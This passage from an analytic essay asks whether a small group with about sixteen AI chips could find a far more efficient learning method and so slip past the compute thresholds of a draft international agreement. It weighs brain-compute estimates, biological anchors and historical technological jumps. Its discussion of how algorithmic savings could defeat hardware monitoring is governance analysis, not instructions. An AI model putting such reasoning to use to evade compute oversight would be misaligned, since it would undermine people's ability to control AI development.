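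In chess, many researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Search succeeded in Go about twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical programs won a competition in the 1970s against programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, using much more computation and much less of that knowledge. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-made definitions of edges and shapes with neural networks that learn nearly everything from examples.

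Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that programmers should build in only the methods that can discover those contents. He thinks two methods, search and learning, can make use of almost any amount of computation. This is good support for a compact core. It also explains how Hanson could be right that what a mind knows is complex and still be wrong about how to put that knowledge there.

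But Sutton attributes the pattern to computation getting steadily cheaper. General methods won because they could use the extra computation and hand-built knowledge couldn't. He adds that if the available computation were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. A group limited to sixteen chips is nearly in that position, apart from gradual improvements in the chips themselves. By Sutton's reasoning, it should expect to gain from specialised tricks, while rivals with whole data centres gain from general principles. People who cite the bitter lesson as evidence that a small team could discover the secret of intelligence usually overlook this part of his argument.

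However, his history covers only a period when compute grew enormously, and it compares general methods with hand-built ones, not with a general method that uses compute far more efficiently. Even the winning methods in computer vision kept some built-in structure. The brain may use a method that is both general and efficient. If so, the lesson would still hold, and the efficient method would win with any amount of compute.

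### How much of the claim survives

The evidence for a short core is fairly strong if "short" means tens of megabytes. Whatever lets a child learn has to be encoded in the genome, and this limit doesn't depend on any theory of the cortex. The ferret experiments make it likely that much of the design is one mechanism used many times. A principle that fits on a page is much more doubtful. Regional differences, innate drives and Yudkowsky's own bag of improvements all suggest a core with a long list of additions, and nobody knows how many of them a working system could do without.

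There is almost no evidence that a compact core would be easy to find. Even Byrnes, who expects very little further research to be needed once a new method does something impressive, says that most of the work comes before that point. Short ideas can also take a long time to discover. The sensitivity conjecture was open for about three decades before a proof of roughly two pages settled it in 2019.

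A compact core could defeat hardware monitoring only if it needed little computation, and most of Byrnes's case has no bearing on that. The cortex could be just as uniform, the genome just as small and chimpanzees just as closely related to us if each neuron did a million times as much calculation as it does. How much a single brain learns in one lifetime is relevant, but it is good evidence for a method that needs little computation only if brains do fairly little calculation. It is also evidence only about human-level intelligence. Byrnes expects to reach superintelligence from there partly by adding neurons, running the system faster and making copies of it, all of which take more hardware.

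## What the brain suggests about the minimum compute

General intelligence does not need a data centre, since a human brain can learn a language, arithmetic and a profession on about 20 watts. Over thirty years, the brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours. xAI used some 60,000 times as much electricity to train Grok 4. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) likewise estimates that a brain needs orders of magnitude less energy for a lifetime of learning than modern AI systems use.

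But a training threshold is measured in operations, and we can't tell from the brain's power use how many operations it performs. The brain may use little energy because it does little calculation, and then a small group could hope to do the same on ordinary chips. Or neurons may do a huge amount of calculation with very little energy per operation, and the group would need far more hardware. To find out which, researchers have to estimate how much calculation a computer would need to do a brain's work.

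### Counting the brain's operations

The standard estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for any mental task a person can do. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only known bridge is made of steel. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks could do the job of the steel, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

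The method Carlsmith trusts most counts the signals between neurons. A neuron sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, to its synapses, where the pulse makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, so spikes cross synapses 10^13 to 10^15 times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each crossing, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires takes about as much again. Carlsmith thinks learning and the brain's slower chemical signals probably fit in the same range, though he is less sure about learning.

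His other methods give more scattered results:

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between cells | 10^13–10^17 |
| The retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10^12–10^15 |
| The retina, as recent neural networks model it | 10^16–10^20 |
| Image recognition in the visual cortex | 10^13–3×10^17 |
| Communication inside the brain | 10^16–3×10^17 |
| Most that an ideal conventional computer could do on 20 watts | about 10^21 |

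The retina appears twice because nobody knows how much of what it does a computer has to copy. The last row uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. That estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic and isn't a strict ceiling, because the brain might compute in ways that erase few bits.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is "more likely than not" enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. The lower figure is his estimate of what would probably be enough, though people often quote it as the speed of the brain. A single H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds the arguments for numbers below his main range stronger than those for numbers above it, and says his numbers "should be held lightly".

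### Byrnes's gaming card

Byrnes, who expects a compact core that needs little compute, lowers Carlsmith's estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He uses the lower count of synapses because he traces the higher one to an unexplained number in a talk. He also allows only 1 FLOP per event, partly because, under one theory, what synapses do in the cortex amounts to a few logical ANDs and ORs.

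Byrnes then claims, "without justification", a further saving of perhaps a hundredfold from programming the brain's learning method directly instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take far longer if it simulated every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes later added an example from video games. A nearly perfect imitation of the Super Nintendo console needed a 3-gigahertz PC, while playable imitations had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, a 120-fold difference that is close to his guess. However, a model that spends 1 FLOP on each spike at a synapse already leaves out nearly all the biology, so the estimate may already include some of the hundredfold saving.

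Byrnes calls 10^14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound". The RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming card, reaches 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s. He gives a 75 per cent chance that one PC with this card could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once researchers have had about three years to refine the method. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a much higher median of 3×10^17 FLOP/s for a human-level system five years after the first one, though Byrnes points out that their test was easier to pass and might allow an inefficient method.

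### Thirty years of learning

These speeds are for running a finished mind. Multiplying by the length of an education gives a rough figure for training one:

10^15 FLOP/s × 30 years (9.5×10^8 seconds) ≈ 10^24 FLOP

This happens to be the level above which the MIRI draft agreement forbids training, and it is a five-hundredth of the compute xAI used for Grok 4. Sixteen H100s, which together perform 2×10^23 FLOP a year, would need nearly five years to perform that much computation. If 10^14 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, they would need less than six months.

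| Speed that matches a brain (FLOP/s) | Thirty years of learning (FLOP) | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 17 days |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | under 6 months |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | nearly 5 years |
| 10^16 | 10^25 | 47 years |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 470 years |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 4.7 million years |

At the low end of Carlsmith's main range, therefore, the draft agreement would hardly regulate the training run, and at the high end the run would take the group more than a century. The group can finish within a year only if a brain's work takes less than about 2×10^14 FLOP/s. That threshold is inside the range but below Carlsmith's figure of 10^15, and he gives no probability that the requirement is that low.

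The table also qualifies Byrnes's claim that one gaming card could train a human-level system. At his upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s, an RTX 4090 running at full speed would take 36 years, longer than the person took to learn. The claim holds only with most of the extra hundredfold saving. With the full saving, matching a brain would take 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, and the card would finish training in two weeks to five months.

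If Carlsmith's range is right, a person's brain needs at most 10^26 FLOP for thirty years, a fifth of what xAI used to train Grok 4. The brain must be getting more out of each operation in some respects, although LLMs learn far more facts than any person does. Byrnes estimates that educating a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much compute as a year of the engineer's work, and he cites an estimate of several hundred million for the same ratio in LLMs. He has no good explanation for the difference beyond "different algorithms are different".

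One explanation Byrnes mentions for the low ratio, from the researcher Carl Shulman among others, is that people stop learning far too early. By the scaling laws for LLMs, a network as large as a brain should train for the equivalent of millions of years, longer than any animal could live. Byrnes doubts that this explains most of the low ratio. If it does, the ratio is low partly because a very large network is trained only briefly, and a group could copy that only if its chips could hold so large a network.

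### A lifetime, or all of evolution

A newborn's brain already has a design, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around different ways of counting evolution's contribution. In a draft report, she estimated how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train an AI with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and she called each estimate a "biological anchor".

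Her lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP above. She multiplied it by about a thousand because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also allowed for AI projects having already come close to 10^24 without transforming anything. Epoch AI's guide to her report gives her final median as 10^28 FLOP. She put only 5 per cent weight on this anchor. Her evolution anchor, which she gave 10 per cent, counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, and arrived at 10^41 FLOP. Most of the remaining weight went to networks that run at the speed of a brain but learn as slowly as the neural networks of 2020. Her estimates for those were between 10^32 and 10^37 FLOP.

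In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes argues that Cotra's factor of a thousand counts the inefficiency of computers twice, because Carlsmith had already included it when converting neurons into computer operations. Byrnes thinks the correction should lower the estimate instead. Some circuits of perhaps 30 neurons only send a wave of activity round in a loop, and a programmer could replace one with a single line of code that calculates a sine. This argument is persuasive for circuits whose purpose is known, but nobody has worked out the purpose of the circuits in most of the cortex.

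The lifetime anchor counts the compute in thirty years of human learning, which is what a training run would take for someone who already has the design. The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP is the compute used to find that design by blind search over populations made up mostly of worms. The genome is too small to pass on much besides the design, so a group that worked out the design by reasoning could skip the search. Byrnes thinks a small team could settle the remaining details "with some trial-and-error". But if finding the design takes even a millionth of the compute evolution used, the group would need 10^35 FLOP, which is more than anyone could buy.

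A search could also need more compute than the 10^41 estimate. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the figure leaves out the animals' surroundings. Evolution took place on a real planet, but a programmer repeating it would have to simulate one.

Cotra forecast that such an AI would arrive around 2050. A 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that this was probably decades too late, mainly because she assumed that methods would become 30 per cent more efficient each year, when their efficiency actually about tripled annually. It credits her with seeing that progress would come from ever more compute. Her success in predicting the path that large companies took is little evidence about the lifetime anchor, which describes a method nobody has used.

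### Memory and the movement of data

Carlsmith assumes in all his figures that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. He warns that the figures can't be used to tell which actual machines would be adequate. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation whose synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes to store. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recreated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

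Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and neuroscience, puts the brain's capacity much lower in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, at about 10 terabytes. But a high-end AI chip holds only about a tenth of a terabyte, so sixteen of them would hold only about a sixth of that. Memory access also limits the chip, which by his figures can do 10^15 operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 numbers from memory in that time. Each synapse in the brain both stores a value and uses it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch anything.

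Suppose a brain-like program has 10^14 synaptic events a second and needs a separate memory fetch for each. Sixteen chips would then run it at about a sixth of human speed, and thirty years of learning would take nearly 190 years, although an estimate based on FLOP alone gives six months. LLM developers avoid this problem by processing many pieces of text at once, so that each parameter they fetch is used in many calculations. A brain-like system could do the same if many copies learned from different experiences and pooled the results. One commenter on the lifetime-anchor essay saw no reason why it couldn't, since animals can't split and merge and so aren't evidence either way. Byrnes agreed that pooling would help, but expects some learning to stay sequential, just as people have to learn multiplication before advanced algebra.

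He also thinks the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. In 2023 he estimated, based partly on a comparison with LLMs, that its 10^14 synapses store at most 10 gigabytes. That is equivalent to learning 100 bits every second for 25 years. A gaming card could read all of it 100 times a second. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes in 2024. This would still fit easily on sixteen H100s, but not in the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the gaming PC.

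His other correction, which matters more for training, is that a system that is still learning may need much more capacity than it will finally use, because it has to keep track of many possible explanations that turn out to be wrong. Developers see something like this when they train a large model and then compress it. So the small-memory argument, even if it is right about running a finished mind, doesn't show that a small machine could train one. Cannell thinks training would take about a thousand chips, more because of memory than speed. He estimates that it would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, which would take sixteen H100s between 5 and 500 years.

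### Is the brain near a limit?

Cannell argues more broadly that computers can't get far past the brain. *Brain Efficiency* explains that if brains use a million times more energy than they need, hardware could still improve by that much after AI reached human level, perhaps very quickly. If brains waste little, reaching human level will already use up most of the room for improvement. His central claim, listed in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, is that the brain is close to the best practical computer that could run on 10 watts, given the trade-offs between size, speed, heat and energy.

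Yudkowsky wrote that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. Cannell replies that the brain runs 10^14 synaptic events a second on 10 watts, so a millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave about one electronvolt per event. He considers this too little for a conventional computer to do the same work reliably. According to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, axons, the fibres that carry spikes, may already be about as thin as physics allows.

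Cannell's critics think he treats the way neurons work as part of the computation itself. One reply is titled *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. A commenter on the prize post noted that the brain releases around 10,000 molecules to pass one spike across a synapse, then pumps them back, and also moves thousands of ions through the cell's membrane. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), made the same point about the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit. Cannell replies that he never meant the ultimate limit, which only exotic reversible computers could approach. On that reading, they disagree less about physics than about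 which designs count as practical.

Most of this dispute doesn't matter to a group with sixteen chips, because it concerns the energy needed for each operation, and the group can't change its chips. It needs a method that requires fewer operations, which Cannell addresses in a separate argument. He doubts that a method many orders of magnitude better exists, because evolution tried out designs for hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar ones in unrelated animals, and researchers have since found much the same solution in neural networks. He too draws on video games. Programmers needed only a few years to get the most out of each new console, and nobody will ever get a modern game to run on a 1970s Atari.

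The convergence is real evidence, but evolution was limited to slow, noisy cells and selected for survival, not scientific ability. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, has pointed out that a program with a network far smaller than an insect's brain can play chess much better than any human. People once thought chess made full use of human intelligence. Science surely makes better use of a brain than chess does, but Christiano thinks nobody knows how much better.

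### From human level to superintelligence

Everything so far concerns a system about as capable as one person. If a brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s, sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could run six such systems at human speed, or one that thinks six times as fast. If it takes 10^14, they could run 64, and if it takes 10^17, they could run only one, at a sixteenth of human speed. Six tireless scientists would be valuable to a small group, but large companies employ thousands of scientists.

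Quality might make up for numbers. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argued that von Neumann's brain used about as much energy as anyone else's but was vastly more productive, so the same hardware must be capable of much better results. The compute needed to go beyond the best humans is harder to estimate, because there is no brain to measure. Cannell assumes that each further level of ability takes about ten times as much training compute. If human level takes 10^24 FLOP, sixteen H100s would need nearly 50 years to reach the next level, or nearly five years if it takes 10^23. The factor of ten is only his assumption, and the system might find a better method itself, but human-level AI on sixteen chips would not automatically become superintelligence on the same chips.

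Byrnes accepts that larger clusters would run smarter systems, but he thinks this should not reassure us, because one or a few AIs at von Neumann's level could cause a catastrophe even if much stronger systems existed elsewhere. That is a good reason to worry about small groups, though such AIs would be weaker than the rival superintelligence in the original question.

### Possible, and within reach

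The brain shows that a physical system can learn to be generally intelligent on 20 watts. If Carlsmith's range is roughly right, it also shows that some program could do this with less compute than xAI used for Grok 4. But a small group would still have to work out how to write that program, and Carlsmith says that creating such a system could be "extremely (even prohibitively) difficult" even for someone who already had a computer that could run it.

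In his essay on the lifetime anchor, Byrnes assumes that human intelligence has a secret sauce fundamentally different from today's neural networks, that people can understand it, and that someone will eventually find it. Given these assumptions, he sees at least a 25 per cent chance that industrial-scale systems would follow within ten years of the discovery and that training one would cost under $10 million, about a fiftieth of Epoch's figure for training Grok 4. When a commenter said that the argument depended on its assumptions, Byrnes agreed that he had argued only for what follows from them.

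His main doubt about the gaming card is that researchers will miss some principle that lets the brain run on little compute, and will make up for it with more hardware. Yudkowsky's guess is much lower. He said he would not be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually fit general intelligence onto a home computer from 1995, but he didn't know whether getting close would take a hundred years or a thousand.

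## Whether a far better method is likely to be still undiscovered

The brain gives some reason to think that a general intelligence could learn on a few chips. But a method that needed only a thousandth of the compute would have saved xAI nearly the whole cost of training Grok 4, and large companies employ many researchers who want to find such a method. That none of them has found one suggests that it either doesn't exist or is hard to find.

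### Why large savings should not stay hidden

Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argues that AI will transform the world before it becomes superintelligent, rather than all at once afterwards. Its central premise, which *miri conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* quotes in full, is that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to invent than the better version. If many people want the better version and the worse one is almost as good, somebody will build the worse one first.

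For training, this means that cruder methods with threefold or tenfold savings should appear before one with a 1,000-fold saving. Any of these cruder methods would be worth millions of dollars to a large developer, which would adopt it and look for the next improvement. Their combined savings could still reach 1,000-fold, but that would take years and competitors would have warning. Christiano similarly argues that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then half that sum, spent six months earlier, should have bought an AI that earned enormous profits.

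He also answers the argument from chimpanzees, replying that evolution never selected them for doing anything like science. The blogger Scott Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because nobody had been trying to sell anything, whereas AI companies are already trying very hard to improve their systems.

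In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano accepted that progress is easier where people have spent little money. He expected DeepMind's rapid success at Go to look fairly smooth after accounting for the change from single programmers to a large team. A newcomer to general AI would compete with an industry that had already invested far more.

Yudkowsky thinks people overlook more than this argument allows. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", an important fact that people could discover but few have. He gives examples of institutions missing such facts, including poor preparation for Covid-19 and years of bad monetary policy in Japan. But the officials responsible had little to gain from getting these right, while a company that cuts its training costs keeps the savings.

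Byrnes partly agrees with the objection. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he loosely attributes to Christiano the view that people who work on a machine-learning method soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. Byrnes generally shares this view, so he has no reason to expect an undiscovered 1,000-fold efficiency gain in LLM training. But the view may not apply to paradigm shifts, where researchers try to do something different instead of doing the same thing more efficiently, and his case depends on that exception. AI companies put most of their money into LLMs, so their failure to find a radically different method is weaker evidence against its existence than the size of the industry suggests.

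### Sudden jumps in past technologies

Christiano believes that history supports his view. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020) is the best-known test of this claim. It collected 38 measures of technological progress, such as bridge length and the strength of chess programs, and looked for records that came much earlier than the previous trend implied.

The researchers measured each jump by how many years it was ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been growing by two units a year. If someone reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a 95-year jump. The researchers recorded jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new record.

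AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least 10 years of progress, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends. The sample was not random, because the researchers followed no formal procedure for choosing cases and deliberately looked for technologies that might have jumped, according to the project's methods page (AI Impacts, 2019).

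Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had helped with the project, tried to correct for this by checking 50 technologies himself. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he counted 12 big jumps and guessed that a third would meet the stricter standard, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that the chance for AI in particular might be as low as 5 per cent, before allowing for the possibility that his own approach was wrong.

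The two AI trends in the survey contained no jump equal to even ten years' worth of progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012, although the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare AlexNet's result with.

### A thousandfold, measured as a factor

The survey is hard to apply to training compute because it measures jumps in years of progress. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a 2,500-fold saving is only seven years of progress, so the survey would not have counted it as a jump. At Byrnes's 30 per cent a year, the same saving would be a jump of 30 years. In a field that is already moving fast, a discovery can therefore be large enough to defeat hardware monitoring and still not count as a "discontinuity".

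It is more useful to ask by what factor each record improved. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events in detail, and together with the survey's own data her account gives approximate factors for eight of them:

| Event | What improved | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure, from 13 to 62.5 metres | 5 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Weight of the largest ship | 5 |
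| First Atlantic telegraph | Time to send 98 words, from over a week to 16 hours | more than 10 |
| Paris Gun | Greatest altitude, from 7.3 to 42.3 kilometres | 6 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 4 |
| Nuclear weapons | Effectiveness by weight compared with TNT, from 2 to 4,500 | 2,250 |
| First intercontinental missile | Time from Moscow to New York, from 14 hours to 24 minutes | 35 |
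| A new superconductor in 1987 | Highest working temperature, from about 30 to 90 kelvin | 3 |

Only nuclear weapons in the table improved by a factor of more than a thousand. The second Atlantic telegraph cable, which the table omits, was much faster than the first and may have beaten ships by a similar factor for short messages. A 2,500-fold saving in training would therefore be about as large as the biggest jump in a set of cases that AI Impacts chose because they contained jumps.

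Grace gives several reasons why nuclear weapons might have been so exceptional. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and by the time they realised it could power a weapon, a huge development project was already worthwhile. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so a slightly smaller bomb does not produce a slightly smaller explosion. A new learning method might share some of these features. Shah doubts that AI has anything like the "entirely new physics" behind the bomb. He sees this as an important disagreement with Yudkowsky, who thinks general intelligence is different in kind from what neural networks do.

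The American bomb project also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so it is a poor example of what a small group can do. The jump was in explosive power per unit of weight. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence was weak, and that is the closer comparison because training compute costs money. In general, Grace found more jumps in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to its overall purpose. She leaves open whether jumps are rarer where people put more effort into improving something, which is Christiano's main claim.

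Transatlantic flight shows how a jump can happen despite steady progress. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft was roughly as fast as an ocean liner, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft kept improving in speed and range, and when one could cross the ocean in 1919, it was four times as fast as the best ship. Still, anyone who had been following aircraft could have predicted this jump. A new learning method could likewise improve for years on toy problems and then overtake LLMs soon after it became able to do the same work.

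### Suitcases, Bitcoin and unsolved proofs

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make sudden advances that someone could have made many years earlier. The few exceptions he offers show that people do overlook good ideas, but none closely resembles a 1,000-fold saving in a field with as much investment as AI.

The wheeled suitcase is the most familiar example of a simple idea that was found late. Bernard Sadow patented one in the early 1970s, thousands of years after the invention of the wheel. But it only made luggage easier to move, and no industry had spent billions looking for the idea. Another example is the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which is thickest where the player usually hits the ball. Professional baseball has plenty of money and a strong interest in better bats, so its incentives are closer to those in AI research, but the bat's advantage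 is small.

Bitcoin is better evidence for a small group. One person or a few people, under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, published the design in 2008, and most of its components dated from the 1990s or earlier. Yudkowsky points out that nobody had built a cryptocurrency a year earlier with 95 per cent of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions. This is a counterexample to the claim that a slightly worse version comes first. But relatively few people had been working on digital money without a bank, and most of them had little funding. If a giant industry had also been working on it, someone might have found the missing step sooner.

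Nuclear chain reactions are a precedent for the size of the jump but not for the delay, because physicists discovered fission in December 1938 and ran the first reactor in December 1942. Byrnes accepts that chain reactions had to wait for nuclear physics, and he asks in a footnote whether AI might also be waiting for some theory. That is possible, but a small group would then have to develop the theory first, which is a much larger task than noticing a trick that everyone else has missed.

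His mathematical example is the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers. A million-dollar prize had not produced a proof by the time he wrote. He doesn't know whether billions would have, and he points out that hard problems can have elegant solutions. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, where confusion lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. But neither case involved anything like the AI industry's spending. The Riemann prize also pays nothing for half a proof, whereas a learning method only half as good as the brain's would be extremely valuable.

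Byrnes doubts that a partly developed method would be valuable. LLMs get useful abilities early by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Until it could do something that LLMs can't, it would attract little money or attention. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replies in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that developers could combine an immature version with LLMs or train it to imitate people too. If he is right, immature versions would be worth selling, and Christiano's argument would also apply to the new paradigm.

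Conventional software offers a closer precedent than any of these. A reader of *Takeoff speeds* suggested looking for new algorithms whose running time grows more slowly with the size of the problem, because such a change can cut running time a hundredfold at once. Christiano knew of no case with a large economic effect and said that even one would make him more sympathetic to the idea of sudden progress. The reader's only example was an unpublished result of his own, and he thought such jumps were most common in problems that few people cared about.

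The fast Fourier transform may be an example of a far better method going unnoticed for a long time. It breaks a signal into its component frequencies and is important in communications and medical imaging. The direct method takes about n² steps for n measurements, while the fast one takes about n × log₂ n. For a million measurements, that is 20 million steps instead of a trillion, a 50,000-fold reduction from a short idea. James Cooley and John Tukey published it in 1965, but Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out a version around 1805, so the method was neglected for 160 years. For most of that time, though, no machine could run it on a million measurements, and once such machines existed, the method became widely known within about two decades. Neural networks have had large budgets for only a little over one decade.

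### Puzzle-solvers with a few million parameters

If a far more efficient method exists, weaker versions of it should have appeared by now. Some people thought two small AI systems from 2025 might be examples. Both did well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles based on work that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

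The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) uses two small networks that update at different speeds, an arrangement inspired by the brain. It has 27 million parameters and was trained on only about 1,000 examples for each type of task. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that HRM scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced the two networks with a single one, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has two layers and 7 million parameters. Llama 3.1-405B has nearly 60,000 times as many parameters. TRM scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, ahead of several LLMs of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the estimate published with her code, the ARC-AGI-1 training run takes about three days on four H100s. A group with sixteen could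 do it in less than a day.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report of a competition that gave *Less is More* its first prize for papers, describes how TRM works. The network starts with the question, a provisional answer and working notes stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times, then uses them to revise the answer, and can repeat this whole cycle up to 16 times. The repetition gives it a chance to correct mistakes without more parameters.

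However, the figure of 1,000 examples makes the learning look more general than it was. The training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers, and the developers multiplied them by rotating the grids and swapping colours. In August 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competition, reported in *The hidden drivers of HRM's performance on ARC-AGI* that HRM scored 32 per cent on the foundation's private puzzles. When ARC Prize replaced the two brain-inspired networks with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, the score was almost as high. The repeated revision of answers mattered much more. ARC Prize also found that HRM owed most of its score to training on the test puzzles' own examples. HRM identified each puzzle by a label, so it couldn't attempt a new one without more training.

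A small network can still need a lot of computation. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing the same layers reduces the number of parameters much more than the amount of computation. The usual test adds further computation, because the system solves many rotated and recoloured copies of each puzzle and takes a vote.

Many other researchers took up the idea within months, which is roughly what Christiano would predict for a promising result. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced another recursive design and, like ARC Prize, reported that HRM's gains probably came mainly from repetition. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examined the role of puzzle labels and of extra computation when answering. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) compared all three systems on the same test, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites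 about ten other variations and analyses. But the follow-up work has largely been limited to puzzles.

The small models are good evidence that LLMs are an inefficient way to solve certain puzzles, but a conventional program can solve any Sudoku without training. A small model would be evidence for a general method that needs little compute if it used what it learned in one area to learn another faster. HRM and TRM train separately for Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, and neither can read the instructions. TRM's score also fell from 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 to 8 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that it learned something narrow. Still, one researcher with a few chips got a surprising result from a simple idea that no large company had published.

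### Investors in a different method

Since 2024, people who expect a different method to replace or greatly improve on current LLMs have also raised a lot of money. Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet, left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a long-standing critic of LLMs, left Meta to start AMI Labs. In March 2026 it announced a funding round of about $1 billion to build systems that learn how the world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience, and was reportedly seeking about $1 billion in early 2026. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory that wants to train AI on far less data, started in 2026 with $180 million.

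When the four companies announced this funding, none had publicly shown a general system that needed only a thousandth of the usual compute. This is weak evidence that no such method exists, because the companies were new and at least one planned to keep its work private. But their existence weakens the claim that nobody is looking beyond LLMs. A small group searching for such a method would now have well-funded competitors, even if it took an unpopular approach.

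Some of these competitors buy a lot of computing power. In April 2025 Google's cloud division said it would supply Safe Superintelligence with TPUs, its own AI chips. Researchers need chips to test ideas, including ones that fail, and may want to scale up whatever works, so the deal doesn't show that Sutskever expects the finished method to need a data centre. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that major ideas had not needed the largest computers of their day. He and his colleagues trained AlexNet on two gaming cards, and the largest model in the original Transformer paper trained for three and a half days on eight chips.

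Even Byrnes, who thinks one gaming card would be enough, expects researchers to use "ten H100s or whatever" in practice, which would be within the draft agreement's limit of sixteen. Greenblatt expects the first useful version to need far more. He thinks someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The chip purchases fit his prediction better, but they would also make sense if Byrnes were right, because a company that can afford a thousand chips has no reason to limit itself to ten while it is still searching.

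### If language models get there first

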